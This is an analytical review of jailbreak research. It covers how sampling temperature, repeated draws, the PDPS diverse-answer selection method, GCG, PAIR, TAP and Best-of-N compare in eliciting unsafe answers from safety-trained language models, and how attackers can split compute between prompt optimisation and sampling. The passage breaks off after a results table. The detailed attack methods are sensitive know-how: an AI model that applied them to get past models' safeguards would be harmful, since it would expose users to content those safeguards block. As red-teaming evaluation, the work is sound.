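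Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 increased the attack success rate (ASR) of eight models by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 86.7% to 84.2%. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2's ASR rose from 79.1% to 84.1% at temperature 0.5, then fell to 82.5% at 1.0. Dimino and colleagues suggest that in both cases too much randomness made the model less coherent. This is plausible for small models, but they didn't test it, and the ASR of the similarly small domyn-small-9B rose slightly.

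Eight of nine models moved in the same direction when the temperature was raised, which suggests a real but small effect. The paper makes a much stronger claim, concluding that randomness significantly increases both the likelihood and the severity of jailbreaks. A rise of half a percentage point is five prompts out of 989, which a second run could easily reverse. The severity-weighted score, which runs from −0.6 to 0.5, changed by at most 0.015 between temperatures 0 and 1.0. Raising the temperature to 1.0 added 0.6 percentage points to the ASR of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, while having an attacker model rewrite the failed prompts over several rounds at temperature 0 raised it from 53.3% to 95.9%.

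The weak effect fits the proposed explanation, since the prompts already worked and the attacker got only one sampled response. But because both conditions were present, we can't tell which one mattered.

Some newer models are trained to reason about whether a request is safe before they answer. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial prompts against this kind of guardrail and found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1.6 made only a marginal difference. The attacks succeeded on up to 90% of requests, so the result also fits the idea that temperature matters little once the prompt forces compliance.

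The result at a temperature of 1.6 is harder to reconcile with the coherence limit, because a temperature that high should have damaged the answers. These models may put more probability on their top tokens, which would keep their answers coherent at high temperatures. The scoring could also have hidden some of the damage, because Chen and colleagues by default average four measures of success, one of which only checks for refusal phrases.

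Park and colleagues report a result that doesn't fit so well. They studied how ordinary system prompts, such as a personality description, change the success of existing jailbreaks, and varied the temperature on Llama-2-7B as a side test. Without an added personality, LAA, an attack that uses token probabilities to optimise a suffix, succeeded on 2% of requests at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1. This is a large effect even though they scored the response to each prompt instead of searching for the best of many.

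Randomness can therefore help even an attacker who draws only one response per prompt. Imagine 50 prompts that each have a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer at temperature 1. One draw from each would yield about ten harmful answers. Greedy decoding would probably yield none, because refusal is the more likely outcome for every prompt. An attack that makes refusal less likely, but still the most likely outcome, can thus look like a failure at temperature 0. Park and colleagues similarly conclude that LAA partly relies on random decoding, and point out that its inventors reported their results at temperature 1.

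The same experiment has another sign that randomness pulls choices towards the middle. At temperature 0, LAA's success rate varied widely with the personality in the system prompt, reaching 58% with a conscientious one, but the differences narrowed as the temperature rose. For AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts written by people, success rates were close together at temperature 0 and spread apart as the temperature rose. Park and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN's prompts fix the model's response under greedy decoding, and that randomness weakens their control and lets the personality have an effect. They found no clear trend for PAIR.

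The PAIR result is evidence against any simple rule. Its ASR stayed between 0% and 18%, so the prompts clearly didn't force compliance, yet extra randomness didn't reliably help, although it did with LAA on the same model. The main experiments used only 50 requests, so each request changes the ASR by two points and noise could easily hide a modest trend. Monteuuis and colleagues also found no systematic effect of temperature.

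*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) looks like a counterexample. It tests PreSafe, a training method that encourages a reasoning model to decide whether a request is safe before reasoning about it. For versions based on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) generally rose with temperature, top-p, and top-k, a setting that limits sampling to the $k$ most probable tokens. Temperature had the strongest effect. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, both models' ASR rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8.

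That climb suggests that temperature can matter even when prompts are adversarial. A prompt that reliably makes one model comply may work only some of the time on a model with better safety training. If PreSafe made refusal the likelier outcome on most of these prompts, as it was meant to, more randomness could still help the attacker considerably. The explanation holds if it refers to how the model responds to a prompt instead of how adversarial the prompt looks.

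Best-of-N jailbreaking provides less clear evidence that repeated attempts matter. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0 reduced its success rate by amounts that differed widely between models. The altered prompts produced varied answers even without random decoding, so the attacker could still benefit from trying repeatedly.

The evidence favours a modified version of the explanation, in which extra randomness helps when the model is most likely to refuse but only slightly less likely to comply. Drawing more answers increases the benefit. Extra randomness does little when the prompt already works, or when unsafe answers are so improbable that they remain unlikely even with the added randomness. No study here varied the temperature, the number of draws and the strength of the prompt together on the same models and with the same judge, which a proper test would require.

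### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

Answers at temperature 0 can vary because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers up.

The order in which a machine adds numbers can change the rounded sum. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Every logit comes from a long chain of such sums. The hardware that runs language models is more precise than this in most steps, but it often stores intermediate results in 16-bit formats that keep only about three digits.

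On a commercial service, the order of the sums can change between two identical requests. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software may split up the calculation differently depending on the batch size, so an answer can depend slightly on how busy the service is. Running the model on a different type or number of chips can also change the order.

These differences usually don't matter, because the most probable token leads by a wide margin. When two tokens are almost tied, though, a change in the last digit can decide which ranks first, and two answers that differ by one early word may end up quite different. Some software treats temperature 0 as a very small positive number to avoid dividing by zero, which again matters only when tokens are nearly tied. Providers can also update a model or its system prompt between two calls, which changes the distribution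 itself.

This variation gives an attacker a poor substitute for sampling. In the three-token example, the logit of "I" is 4 points above that of "Here", a gap too large for rounding error to close. Asking again at temperature 0 helps mainly with requests the model is already close to complying with. Therefore, 1,000 near-identical refusals at temperature 0 are very weak evidence about what would happen at temperature 1.

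Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice of tokens, but on a commercial service numerical differences remain, so researchers can reproduce results only approximately. Park and colleagues used temperature 0 in their main experiments to eliminate sampling variance, which is reasonable for the open models they tested. A provider that fixes the temperature at 0 as a defence will remove most of the variation, but not all of it.

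## How can a few answers cover what a thousand random ones would?

An attacker who samples independently gets mostly refusals. If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, most of the other 99% repeat the same refusal in slightly different words. Each repeat takes about as much compute to generate as the first and adds almost no information. Developers who look for failures before release have the same problem, and they also have to grade all those answers.

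A refusal is usually recognisable from its first words, so an attacker has little reason to generate the rest. If unsafe answers also differ clearly from refusals, the attacker can start many answers and finish only a few that are unlike each other. Suppose that 10 of 1,024 openings lead to unsafe answers and the rest lead to near-identical refusals. Finishing 16 openings at random gives only about a 15% chance of including any of the 10. A rule that always adds the opening least like those already chosen would probably include one after a few picks, because once it has chosen a refusal, the unsafe openings differ more from that choice than the other refusals do.

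PDPS, the method of Hajra and colleagues, relies on this idea. It starts 1,024 answers and finishes 16 or 64.

### Do unsafe answers really differ from refusals?

To check, Hajra and colleagues computed embeddings of 1,024 answers that Llama-2-13B-Chat gave to three harmful requests. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. The researchers computed each one by averaging the model's last-layer hidden states over the answer. They then used a program called UMAP to plot the embeddings as points on a flat map, and coloured each point by how likely the answer was to be unsafe. For most of the requests, the unsafe answers formed compact clusters largely separate from the safe ones.

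Some unsafe answers still lay among safe ones. In a second set of plots, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, safe and unsafe answers overlapped considerably for one of three requests. Even there, the answers on one side of the map were mostly unsafe and those on the other mostly safe. Hajra and colleagues suspect that their embeddings are too crude and that better ones would separate the answers more clearly, but they didn't test this.

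Maps of six requests are weak evidence, particularly because UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances and can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. The maps also show finished answers, whereas PDPS makes its first selection after 64 tokens. How well PDPS works is therefore a better test of the assumption than the maps.

### From 1,024 openings to 16 answers

PDPS alternates between extending answers and discarding most of them. The table shows the schedule for 16 final answers.

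| Round | Answers extended | New tokens per answer | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

In the first round, the model writes 64 tokens of each answer, sampling at temperature 1 with no top-p limit so that unlikely openings can appear. PDPS then selects 256 varied openings and discards the other 768. The model extends the selected openings by another 64 tokens, and the process repeats until 16 answers reach the full length of 512 tokens. For 64 final answers, there are only three rounds, and the model extends the last 64 answers by 384 tokens each.

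The 16-answer schedule generates at most 94,208 tokens, 18% of the 524,288 needed for 1,024 full-length answers. The first round uses most of the schedule's tokens. It has to be broad because PDPS can't recover an opening that never appeared or that it discarded too early.

### Choosing a varied subset

For each selection, PDPS looks for a subset $A$ of $n$ partial answers with a high score

$$J(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in A} q(s) + \lambda \cdot \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{\{s,t\} \subset A} d(s,t).$$

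The first term is the average quality of the selected answers. Quality, $q(s)$, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. It is a rough measure of fluency that doesn't penalise longer texts. The second term is the average distance between pairs of answers, where $d(s,t)$ is the angle between their embeddings. The number $\lambda$ sets how much variety counts relative to quality.

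Finding the best subset exactly is impractical, since there are more than $10^{248}$ ways to choose 256 openings from 1,024. PDPS instead uses a greedy rule, which adds one answer at a time and never reconsiders. If $T$ is the set of answers chosen so far, the next is the one with the highest value of

$$q(s) + \frac{\lambda}{n-1}\sum_{u \in T} d(s,u).$$

Suppose someone asks what to do on a rainy Sunday, and PDPS has to keep two of three partial answers. A suggests a museum, B suggests the same museum in different words, and C suggests baking bread. Their quality scores are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.40. The distance between A and B is 0.1, C is 0.9 away from both, and $\lambda$ is 1.

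The rule first picks A, which has the highest quality, because there are no distances to count yet. For the second pick, B scores $0.58 + 0.1 = 0.68$ and C scores $0.40 + 0.9 = 1.30$, so the rule keeps A and C, which is also the best pair overall.

| Pair | Average quality | Distance | Score $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.40 |
| B and C | 0.49 | 0.9 | 1.39 |

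Quality alone would have favoured the two museum answers. With a harmful request, the quality term probably favours refusals, because a model trained to refuse gives their words high probabilities. The distance term keeps refusals from filling the whole selection.

The greedy rule doesn't always find the best subset, but Hajra and colleagues state that its score is at least half the highest possible one. Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012) proved this in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, as part of work on problems such as choosing search results that are both relevant and varied. Their proof applies to distances that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The angle between embeddings obeys this inequality. It implies that if two answers in the best subset are far apart,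 no other answer can be close to both, so the rule can still find a fairly distant answer after poor early choices.

The proof by Borodin and colleagues doesn't directly cover PDPS, because their rule counts half of the gain in quality and all of the gain in distance, while PDPS counts all of the quality and half of the distance. In practice this hardly matters, because Hajra and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 64. Quality lies between 0 and 1, so an increase of 1/64, or 0.016, in the average distance outweighs any possible difference in average quality. PDPS therefore selects almost entirely for distance, and Borodin and colleagues show that greedy selection by distance alone also achieves at least half the optimum.

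*Result Diversification by Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms with Theoretical Guarantees* (2021) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than half of the best possible score. The hardness argument that Borodin and colleagues cite depends on an unproven assumption that finding certain hidden structures in random networks is hard.

The guarantee covers the score of a single selection from the answers available at that point, not the whole sequence of selections. It also doesn't ensure that any of the chosen answers is unsafe. That depends on whether unsafe answers differ from refusals, which no theorem guarantees.

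### Varied words and varied meanings

Diverse beam search is an older way to get varied answers from one prompt, and Hajra and colleagues use it as a comparison. It modifies ordinary beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called beams. At each step, ordinary beam search tries every possible next token for each beam and keeps the extensions with the highest total probability. Its final texts tend to be near-copies, because most of them extend the same high-probability beam and differ only towards the end.

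Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, divided the beams into groups to prevent this. At each position, the first group chooses its token as usual. Later groups lose points for choosing a token that earlier groups chose there, and the penalty grows with the number of groups that chose it. The method produced more varied lists than ordinary beam search for image captions, translations and questions about pictures.

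The penalty compares tokens position by position rather than comparing meanings. "Sorry, I can't help with that" and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" are the same refusal, but the extra words shift the rest of the sentence, so few tokens match and the second version largely avoids the penalty. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledged that small shifts in token position can get around it. They also tried penalties based on repeated phrases and on word embeddings, but the simple version performed best on their tasks.

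A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem. When Hajra and colleagues raised it from 1 to 64 on Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench with 64 answers fell from 22% to 14%. The method returned more empty answers, and the average number of non-empty ones fell from 22 to 11.

Even at the original penalty of 1, only about a third of the answers contained any text, so this was a weak version of the baseline. Vijayakumar and colleagues had found that penalties from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well on most of their tasks. A lower penalty might have produced more usable answers, but the experiment included only values of 1 and higher.

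### Results on four models

The main experiments used two older Llama-2 chat models and two Qwen models, with the same four test sets and judge as the plain sampling tests. The table shows the ASR averaged over the test sets. Each column heading gives the number of full-length answers per request.

| Model | PDPS, 16 | Independent, 16 | Diverse beam search, 16 | PDPS, 64 | Independent, 64 | Diverse beam search, 64 | Independent, 1,024 |
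|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 86% | 21% | 20% | 91% | 43% | 39% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B | 82% | 48% | 30% | 99% | 77% | 38% | over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 67% | 75% | 98% | 87% | 94% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 45% | 48% | 98% | 74% | 76% | 99% |
| All four | 83% | 45% | 43% | 96% | 70% | 61% | 97% |

PDPS beat independent sampling in all 16 combinations of model and test set, whether it used 16 or 64 answers. With 64 answers, it nearly matched 1,024 independent ones. The advantage was largest where unsafe answers were rare. On AdvBench, 16 independent answers from Llama-2-7B gave an attack success rate of 9%, compared with 77% for PDPS. On MaliciousInstruct with Qwen2.5-7B, where independent sampling already reached 82%, PDPS added only 7 percentage points.

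Diverse beam search, which pushes answers to use different words, did better than independent sampling on both Qwen models but worse on both Llama models. On Llama-2-13B, going from 16 to 64 answers raised its AdvBench ASR only from 21% to 22%, while the ASR for independent sampling rose from 29% to 67%.

On AdvBench with Llama-2-7B, PDPS with 64 answers had a higher ASR than 1,024 independent answers, 81% against 73%. PDPS shouldn't do better on average. Every answer it finishes began as one of 1,024 random openings and continued at random, so finishing all 1,024 would find at least as many failures. The eight-point difference must come from chance or from some difference between the runs, so gaps of a few points elsewhere in the results deserve little weight. The gaps of 30 or 60 points between PDPS and independent sampling are far too large to explain this way.

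Comparing the methods at equal numbers of answers favors PDPS, however, because PDPS also generates all the openings that it discards. The 64-answer version generates up to 106,496 tokens per request, as many as 208 full-length independent answers. We can roughly estimate what 208 independent answers would achieve by drawing a straight line on logarithmic scales between the measured results at 64 and 1,024 draws. On AdvBench this gives about 49% for Llama-2-7B, where PDPS reached 81%, and about 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, where PDPS reached 97%. By this estimate, PDPS keeps a large advantage on Llama-2-7B, which rarely gives unsafe answers, and a small one on Qwen2.5-7B. The count also assumes that every answer runs to its full length, but refusals often end early, so independent sampling uses fewer tokens and the gap narrows further.

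Hajra and colleagues also measured running time for the 64-answer version, which took 8% to 29% as long as generating 1,024 full answers. On Qwen3-14B, the figure fell from 29% for answers of 512 tokens to 8% for answers of 4,096, because the first rounds take the same time however long the final answers are. On Llama-2-13B, it stayed between 10% and 17% with no clear trend, which the researchers attribute to uneven use of the graphics processor. Sampling 64 independent answers should take about 6%. Diverse beam search took about as long as PDPS, but on Llama-2-13B it ran out of memory when the answers exceeded 2,048 tokens.

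### How varied the unsafe answers were

Hajra and colleagues also measured how much the unsafe answers to the same request differed, which the ASR can't show. They used several measures of wording and two of meaning. The table gives three of these measures for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench with 64 answers.

| Method | Distinct word pairs | Self-BLEU-4 | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
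| Diverse beam search | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| PDPS | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The first measure is the number of different two-word sequences relative to the length of the text. Self-BLEU-4 measures how much an answer's sequences of up to four words recur in the other answers, so a lower value means more variety. Cosine distance between embeddings reflects differences in meaning. These embeddings came from a separate sentence model, so PDPS wasn't evaluated with the embeddings it had used to select answers.

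PDPS had the most varied answers on all three measures, and diverse beam search had the least varied. In the paper's samples, the diverse beam search answers mostly repeat one outline with small changes, while the PDPS answers describe different approaches. One PDPS sample is close to gibberish, which is unsurprising given how little weight selection gives to quality.

Answers can also be more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. For Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, independent sampling had slightly more distinct word pairs than PDPS (0.69 against 0.67), but its answers were closer in meaning (a cosine distance of 0.27 against 0.31). Each method's averages include only requests for which it found at least two unsafe answers, so the methods are partly scored on different requests, which could explain small differences like these.

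Tests with other settings also support the coherence limit on temperature. On Qwen2.5-7B, PDPS's ASR peaked at temperature 1 and fell at higher temperatures, much as Beyer and colleagues had found with plain sampling on Llama 3.1 8B. Increasing $\lambda$ helped at first and then made little difference, presumably because distance was already deciding almost every choice.

### Selecting without a judge

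PDPS selects partial answers without using a judge to score their harmfulness. Adding a harm score to the quality term would be easy, and Hajra and colleagues expect that it might raise the ASR. They left it out because selection would then inherit the judge's blind spots. A judge trained on familiar kinds of harm may give a low score to an unusual one, and PDPS would discard that answer before anyone saw it. Selecting for distance keeps unusual answers regardless of how a judge would score them.

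PDPS doesn't distinguish unsafe answers from other unusual ones. A refusal in another language, a joke or a passage of nonsense may be just as far from the standard refusal, and each takes a place that an unsafe answer could have had. This matters more with 16 places than with 64.

A judge still decides at the end which answers count as harmful, so if PDPS finds a new kind of failure that the HarmBench classifier doesn't recognise, the published ASR leaves it out. Developers get the full benefit of selecting without a judge only if people, or a different judge, also read the final answers, which is more feasible with 64 varied answers than with 1,024.

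PDPS also doesn't show how often ordinary users would see the failures it finds. It deliberately favours rare answers, so the share of unsafe answers in its final set isn't an estimate of $\rho$, the chance that a single random answer is unsafe. A developer who also wants to estimate that chance might use the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which creates unsafe versions of the target model that produce harmful answers more often. It then uses importance sampling, a statistical method that corrects for the altered probabilities, to estimate how likely the original model is to give such answers.

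### Where PDPS may fail

PDPS relies on unsafe answers differing in meaning from refusals, and Hajra and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every model or request. An answer that opens with a long warning and then complies might look like a refusal in its first 64 tokens, and PDPS would probably discard it. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer could cause the same problem, since the first 64 tokens may not show whether they will comply.

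Less variety can also be more dangerous. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* studied systems that generate several candidate answers and use them to find the best one, and found that reducing the candidates' variety made unsafe outputs much more likely. These systems are designed to return their best candidate, whereas an attacker using PDPS needs only one harmful answer from the whole set.

To attack a closed model with PDPS, an attacker would need a substitute for the model's hidden states and token probabilities. The attacker would also have to stop each answer after 64 tokens and later continue the chosen ones, which not every service allows. Hajra and colleagues tested PDPS only on open models.

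The main results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the Llama-2 models date from 2023. On the larger Qwen3-32B, PDPS succeeded on fewer than half of the AdvBench requests with 64 answers. We therefore can't tell from these results how well the method would work against the much larger models that companies now offer.

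## How do these attacks compare and combine with adversarial prompting?

Hajra and colleagues compared plain sampling and PDPS with five prompt-search attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using AdvBench: GCG, PAIR, TAP, ASETF and PiF. TAP resembles PAIR, but its attacker model explores a branching tree of rewrites. ASETF optimises a suffix as a set of numbers and then translates it into readable text. PiF alters the prompt so that the model's attention mechanism puts less weight on the words that reveal the harmful intent.

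| Attack | What it searches | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| PDPS, 16 answers | Answers | 71% |
| Diverse beam search, 16 answers | Answers | 57% |
| Independent sampling, 16 answers | Answers | 49% |
| GCG | Prompts | 48% |
| PAIR | Prompts | 29% |
| TAP | Prompts | 26% |
| PiF | Prompts | 22% |
| ASETF | Prompts | 15% |

Hajra and colleagues conclude that searching prompts can't replace searching answers, and add that the prompt searches took much longer to run. But the comparison favoured the sampling methods, which got 16 answers per request while GCG, PiF and ASETF got one. It is unclear from the description how many answers counted towards the scores for PAIR and TAP. The paper gives no success rate for a single answer to the unaltered request, but it is almost certainly far below the 48% that GCG's prompts achieved with one answer, because the success rate of independent sampling was still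 climbing steeply at 16 draws.

The researchers partly tested this by drawing more answers at temperature 1 to each prompt that GCG, PiF and ASETF had produced. The ASR of all three attacks kept rising with the number of answers, so the scores in the table understate how effective the attacks can be.

PDPS had a further advantage because producing its 16 finished answers can take as many tokens as producing 184 full ones. The sampling runs also added a fixed random suffix to the request, so even the independent draws weren't answers to the request alone.

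In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) made a comparison without the random suffix, but it has the same imbalance. They sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, using fairly cautious sampling settings (a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and a limit of 40 candidate tokens). At least one answer was judged harmful by a Qwen3 model for 50% of the requests, compared with 0% when each request was sent only once. Under the same judge, GCG succeeded on 18% of requests with one answer each, and PAIR on 8% with at most nine.

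If every request had the same chance of an unsafe answer, a success rate of 50% after 100 draws would imply a chance of about 0.7% per draw, and plain sampling would need about 29 draws to match the 18% that GCG reached with one answer. Because the chance differs between requests, the success rate rises faster over the first draws than this estimate assumes. One GCG answer was therefore worth many plain answers, but at most about 29.

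The number of attempts can even change which of two prompt attacks ranks higher. On another model, Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared rewriting, in which the target model itself rephrases the request, with DeepInception, which places the request inside nested science fiction stories. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 answers and DeepInception only one. When each could generate at most five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

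### Equal numbers of queries

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on five target models with 200 HarmBench requests. Each attack got the same number of calls to the target model, with every answer counted as one call. None of the attacks was plain resampling; the closest was Best-of-N jailbreaking.

On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher attack success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% against 43.5%), but Best-of-N had overtaken it by 100 calls.

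| Attack, 100 calls per request | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

A guided search usually gets its first successes sooner, because each rewrite builds on earlier replies. The success rate of random attempts rises more slowly but keeps rising. The results behind the average also differ widely between models. On OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, Best-of-N reached 92.0% and 71.0%, compared with TAP's 58.0% and 22.5%. To explain the results of a different attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, He et al. suggest that these models refuse in such uniform language that their replies give the attack little information for choosing its next strategy. The same explanation could apply to TAP.

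On GPT-4o, the only closed model in this test, prompt search was still well ahead of Best-of-N after 100 calls. Plain resampling would probably have done even worse than Best-of-N, since Hughes and colleagues found that most of Best-of-N's success comes from its random alterations to the prompt.

ReNeLLM, in which an attacker model rewrites the request and nests it in a structured scenario, beat every other method and needed only 3.9 calls to the target on average. But it can call the attacker model many times before it queries the target. These extra calls matter little if only calls to the target are scarce, but they matter more to an attacker who pays for all the computation. A few fixed templates can also be hard to beat at a small budget. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, achieved an average ASR of 90.7% with eight templates and one answer to each.

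### Dividing a budget between prompts and answers

Beyer and colleagues measure cost in arithmetic operations instead of calls. They treat an attack as $T$ rounds in which the attacker can improve the prompt and also draw some number of answers, $n_t$, to the current version. If improving the prompt in round $t$ costs $C^{\text{opt}}_t$ and each answer costs $C^{\text{sample}}_t$, an attacker with a total budget of $B$ has to satisfy

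$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( C^{\text{opt}}_t + n_t \, C^{\text{sample}}_t \right) \le B.$$

Within that limit, the attacker chooses $T$ and the numbers $n_1, \dots, n_T$ to get the most harmful answer possible. Standard GCG is one extreme, using almost the entire budget on the prompt, and plain repeated sampling is the other, using all of it on answers.

To find the best split between optimising the prompt and sampling answers, Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on four open models and saved the prompt from every round. They then sampled many answers to each saved prompt, which let them calculate what any mix of the two would have achieved. Besides GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, they used BEAST, which builds a suffix through a form of beam search, and REINFORCE-GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge's harm scores.

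The table shows how many 256-token answers one optimisation step would pay for, and the success rates on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | Cost of one step, in answers | ASR, 1 draw | ASR, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 322 | 71% | 96% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 37% | 68% |
| GCG | 92 | 32% | 65% |
| BEAST | 45 | 21% | 52% |
| PAIR | 35 | 12% | 36% |

The extra 49 answers raised the ASR of every attack by 24 to 33 percentage points, and for GCG, generating them took only about as much compute as half an optimisation step. At equal compute, shifting effort from optimisation to sampling raised the ASR by as much as 37 points. Attackers could also match the harm of the standard attack with as little as a hundredth of its compute. Doing so with the least compute took 100 to 200 answers and far fewer optimisation steps. For more harmful results, the best number of answers was higher, often close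 to 500, the largest number tested.

The timing of the sampling mattered less. Results were similar whether the attacker drew all the answers at the end, spread them evenly over the rounds or concentrated them in the last few rounds. More sampling also helped BEAST and PAIR on Llama 3.1 70B, but all the other evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

The GCG runs by Nguyen and colleagues used 250 steps with the same number of candidates per step, so optimizing each prompt took about as much compute as generating 23,000 answers. Yet the single answer sampled from each optimized prompt was no more effective than 29 answers to the plain prompt. Sampling more answers from each optimized prompt would have made GCG look better, but it is hard to justify using that much compute on a prompt that is used only once.

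The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, because an appendix lists absolute compute figures that imply a range of about 26 to 420 answers per step instead of 35 to 392. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that less computation saves time only if the hardware generates many answers in parallel. Drawing 200 answers one after another may take longer than the figures suggest.

### What optimisation changes in the answers

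A prompt that has gone through hundreds of optimisation steps still benefits from 50 draws. Beyer and colleagues examined how the judge's harm scores were distributed over the course of each attack, which may help explain why. The scores mostly fell into two or three groups. Refusals scored below 0.1, answers that complied but were incomplete or off the point scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers scored higher. A few very harmful answers appeared early in the attack, and the groups remained at the end.

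Optimisation mainly reduced the number of refusals. Among answers that weren't refusals, the share that was seriously harmful hardly changed on most models. The exception was a Llama 2 7B model with extra safety training.

In the earlier approximation of $\rho$, optimising the prompt raises the chance of getting past a refusal but not the hazard. If these are 5% and 20%, as in the earlier example, $\rho$ is 1%. An optimised prompt that raises the 5% to 50% increases $\rho$ to 10%. A single answer still fails nine times out of ten, but the chance of at least one success in 50 draws rises from 39% to over 99%.

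GCG's usual objective rewards the model for complying but not for being useful, which could explain why harmfulness stayed flat. But REINFORCE-GCG, which rewards harmful answers directly, showed almost the same pattern. Beyer and colleagues first attributed the pattern to a mismatch between the judge that guided the attack and the one that graded it, but using the same judge for both made little difference, and they did not identify the cause.

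They also found that many later prompts were no better than the first. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. On two models, AutoDAN had little room to improve because its handwritten starting templates already worked well. The researchers suspected that much of PAIR's reported success comes from drawing a new answer in every round. The results for Llama 3.1 8B support this, since 50 draws from PAIR's prompts gave an ASR of 36%, while 50 draws from the unaltered request gave 46%.

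### New prompts or more answers to the same one?

An attacker who doesn't optimise at all still has a choice. They can send the same text again or make a cheap random change first, as Best-of-N does. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, studied how to divide attempts between the two. Suppose the attacker makes $V$ random variants of a request and draws $M$ answers to each. If $p$ is the chance that an answer to a particular variant is unsafe, the attack succeeds with probability

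$$1 - \left( \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^M\right] \right)^V,$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over all the variants the attacker might make.

For a fixed total of $VM$ draws, taking one answer per variant ($M = 1$) is never worse than any other choice. Suppose one variant in ten gives an unsafe answer half the time and the other nine never do. Twenty answers to a single random variant succeed about 10% of the time, because the attacker picks a useless variant nine times out of ten. One answer to each of twenty random variants succeeds 64% of the time. The two strategies would be equal only if all variants had the same $p$.

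Each new variant takes extra compute because the model has to process the prompt before it answers, but it can reuse that work for further answers to the same prompt. According to Beyer and colleagues' figures, processing a GCG prompt takes about 0.8 times as much compute as generating an answer, and processing one of AutoDAN's long prompts takes about three times as much. In Biroli's model, it is best to sample several answers per variant when a new variant takes more compute than a new answer. For the four safety-tuned models he fitted, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the best number is roughly 2 to 15 answers per variant.

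That range is rough because the fitted values depend on the judge. Biroli mostly used one that flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, while a second judge flagged 0.3% of the same answers. People who checked a sample without seeing the labels agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The argument for spreading draws over many variants doesn't depend on these numbers, but it assumes that the random changes preserve the request's meaning and don't lower the average chance of success.

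### Prompts that make the opening unpredictable

If the attacker is going to draw many answers anyway, the prompt doesn't have to make a harmful answer likely every time. Beyer and colleagues designed a new objective for GCG around this idea. Instead of pushing the model towards an agreeing opening, the suffix makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. The measure of unpredictability is entropy,

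$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible first token. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and highest if all tokens are equally likely. The calculation leaves out control tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, since making those likelier would only produce empty replies.

In the earlier example with three opening tokens, the compliant "Here" had a probability of 1.6% at temperature 1. At maximum entropy, each token would have a probability of one third. "Here" would be about 20 times as likely as before, and 50 draws would almost certainly include it. Greedy decoding would not reliably benefit, because no token would be more likely than the others.

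A higher temperature would also flatten the probability distribution for every later token, whereas the entropy objective applies only to the first. When Beyer and colleagues extended the objective to more tokens, results didn't improve and the text sometimes became incoherent.

The table compares the usual agreement objective with the entropy objective, using 50 draws from the final prompt.

| Model | Agreement, 5 steps | Entropy, 5 steps | Agreement, 250 steps | Entropy, 250 steps |
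|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 64% | 79% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% | 56% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra safety training | 4% | 5% | 52% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 7% | 3% | 11% | 7% |

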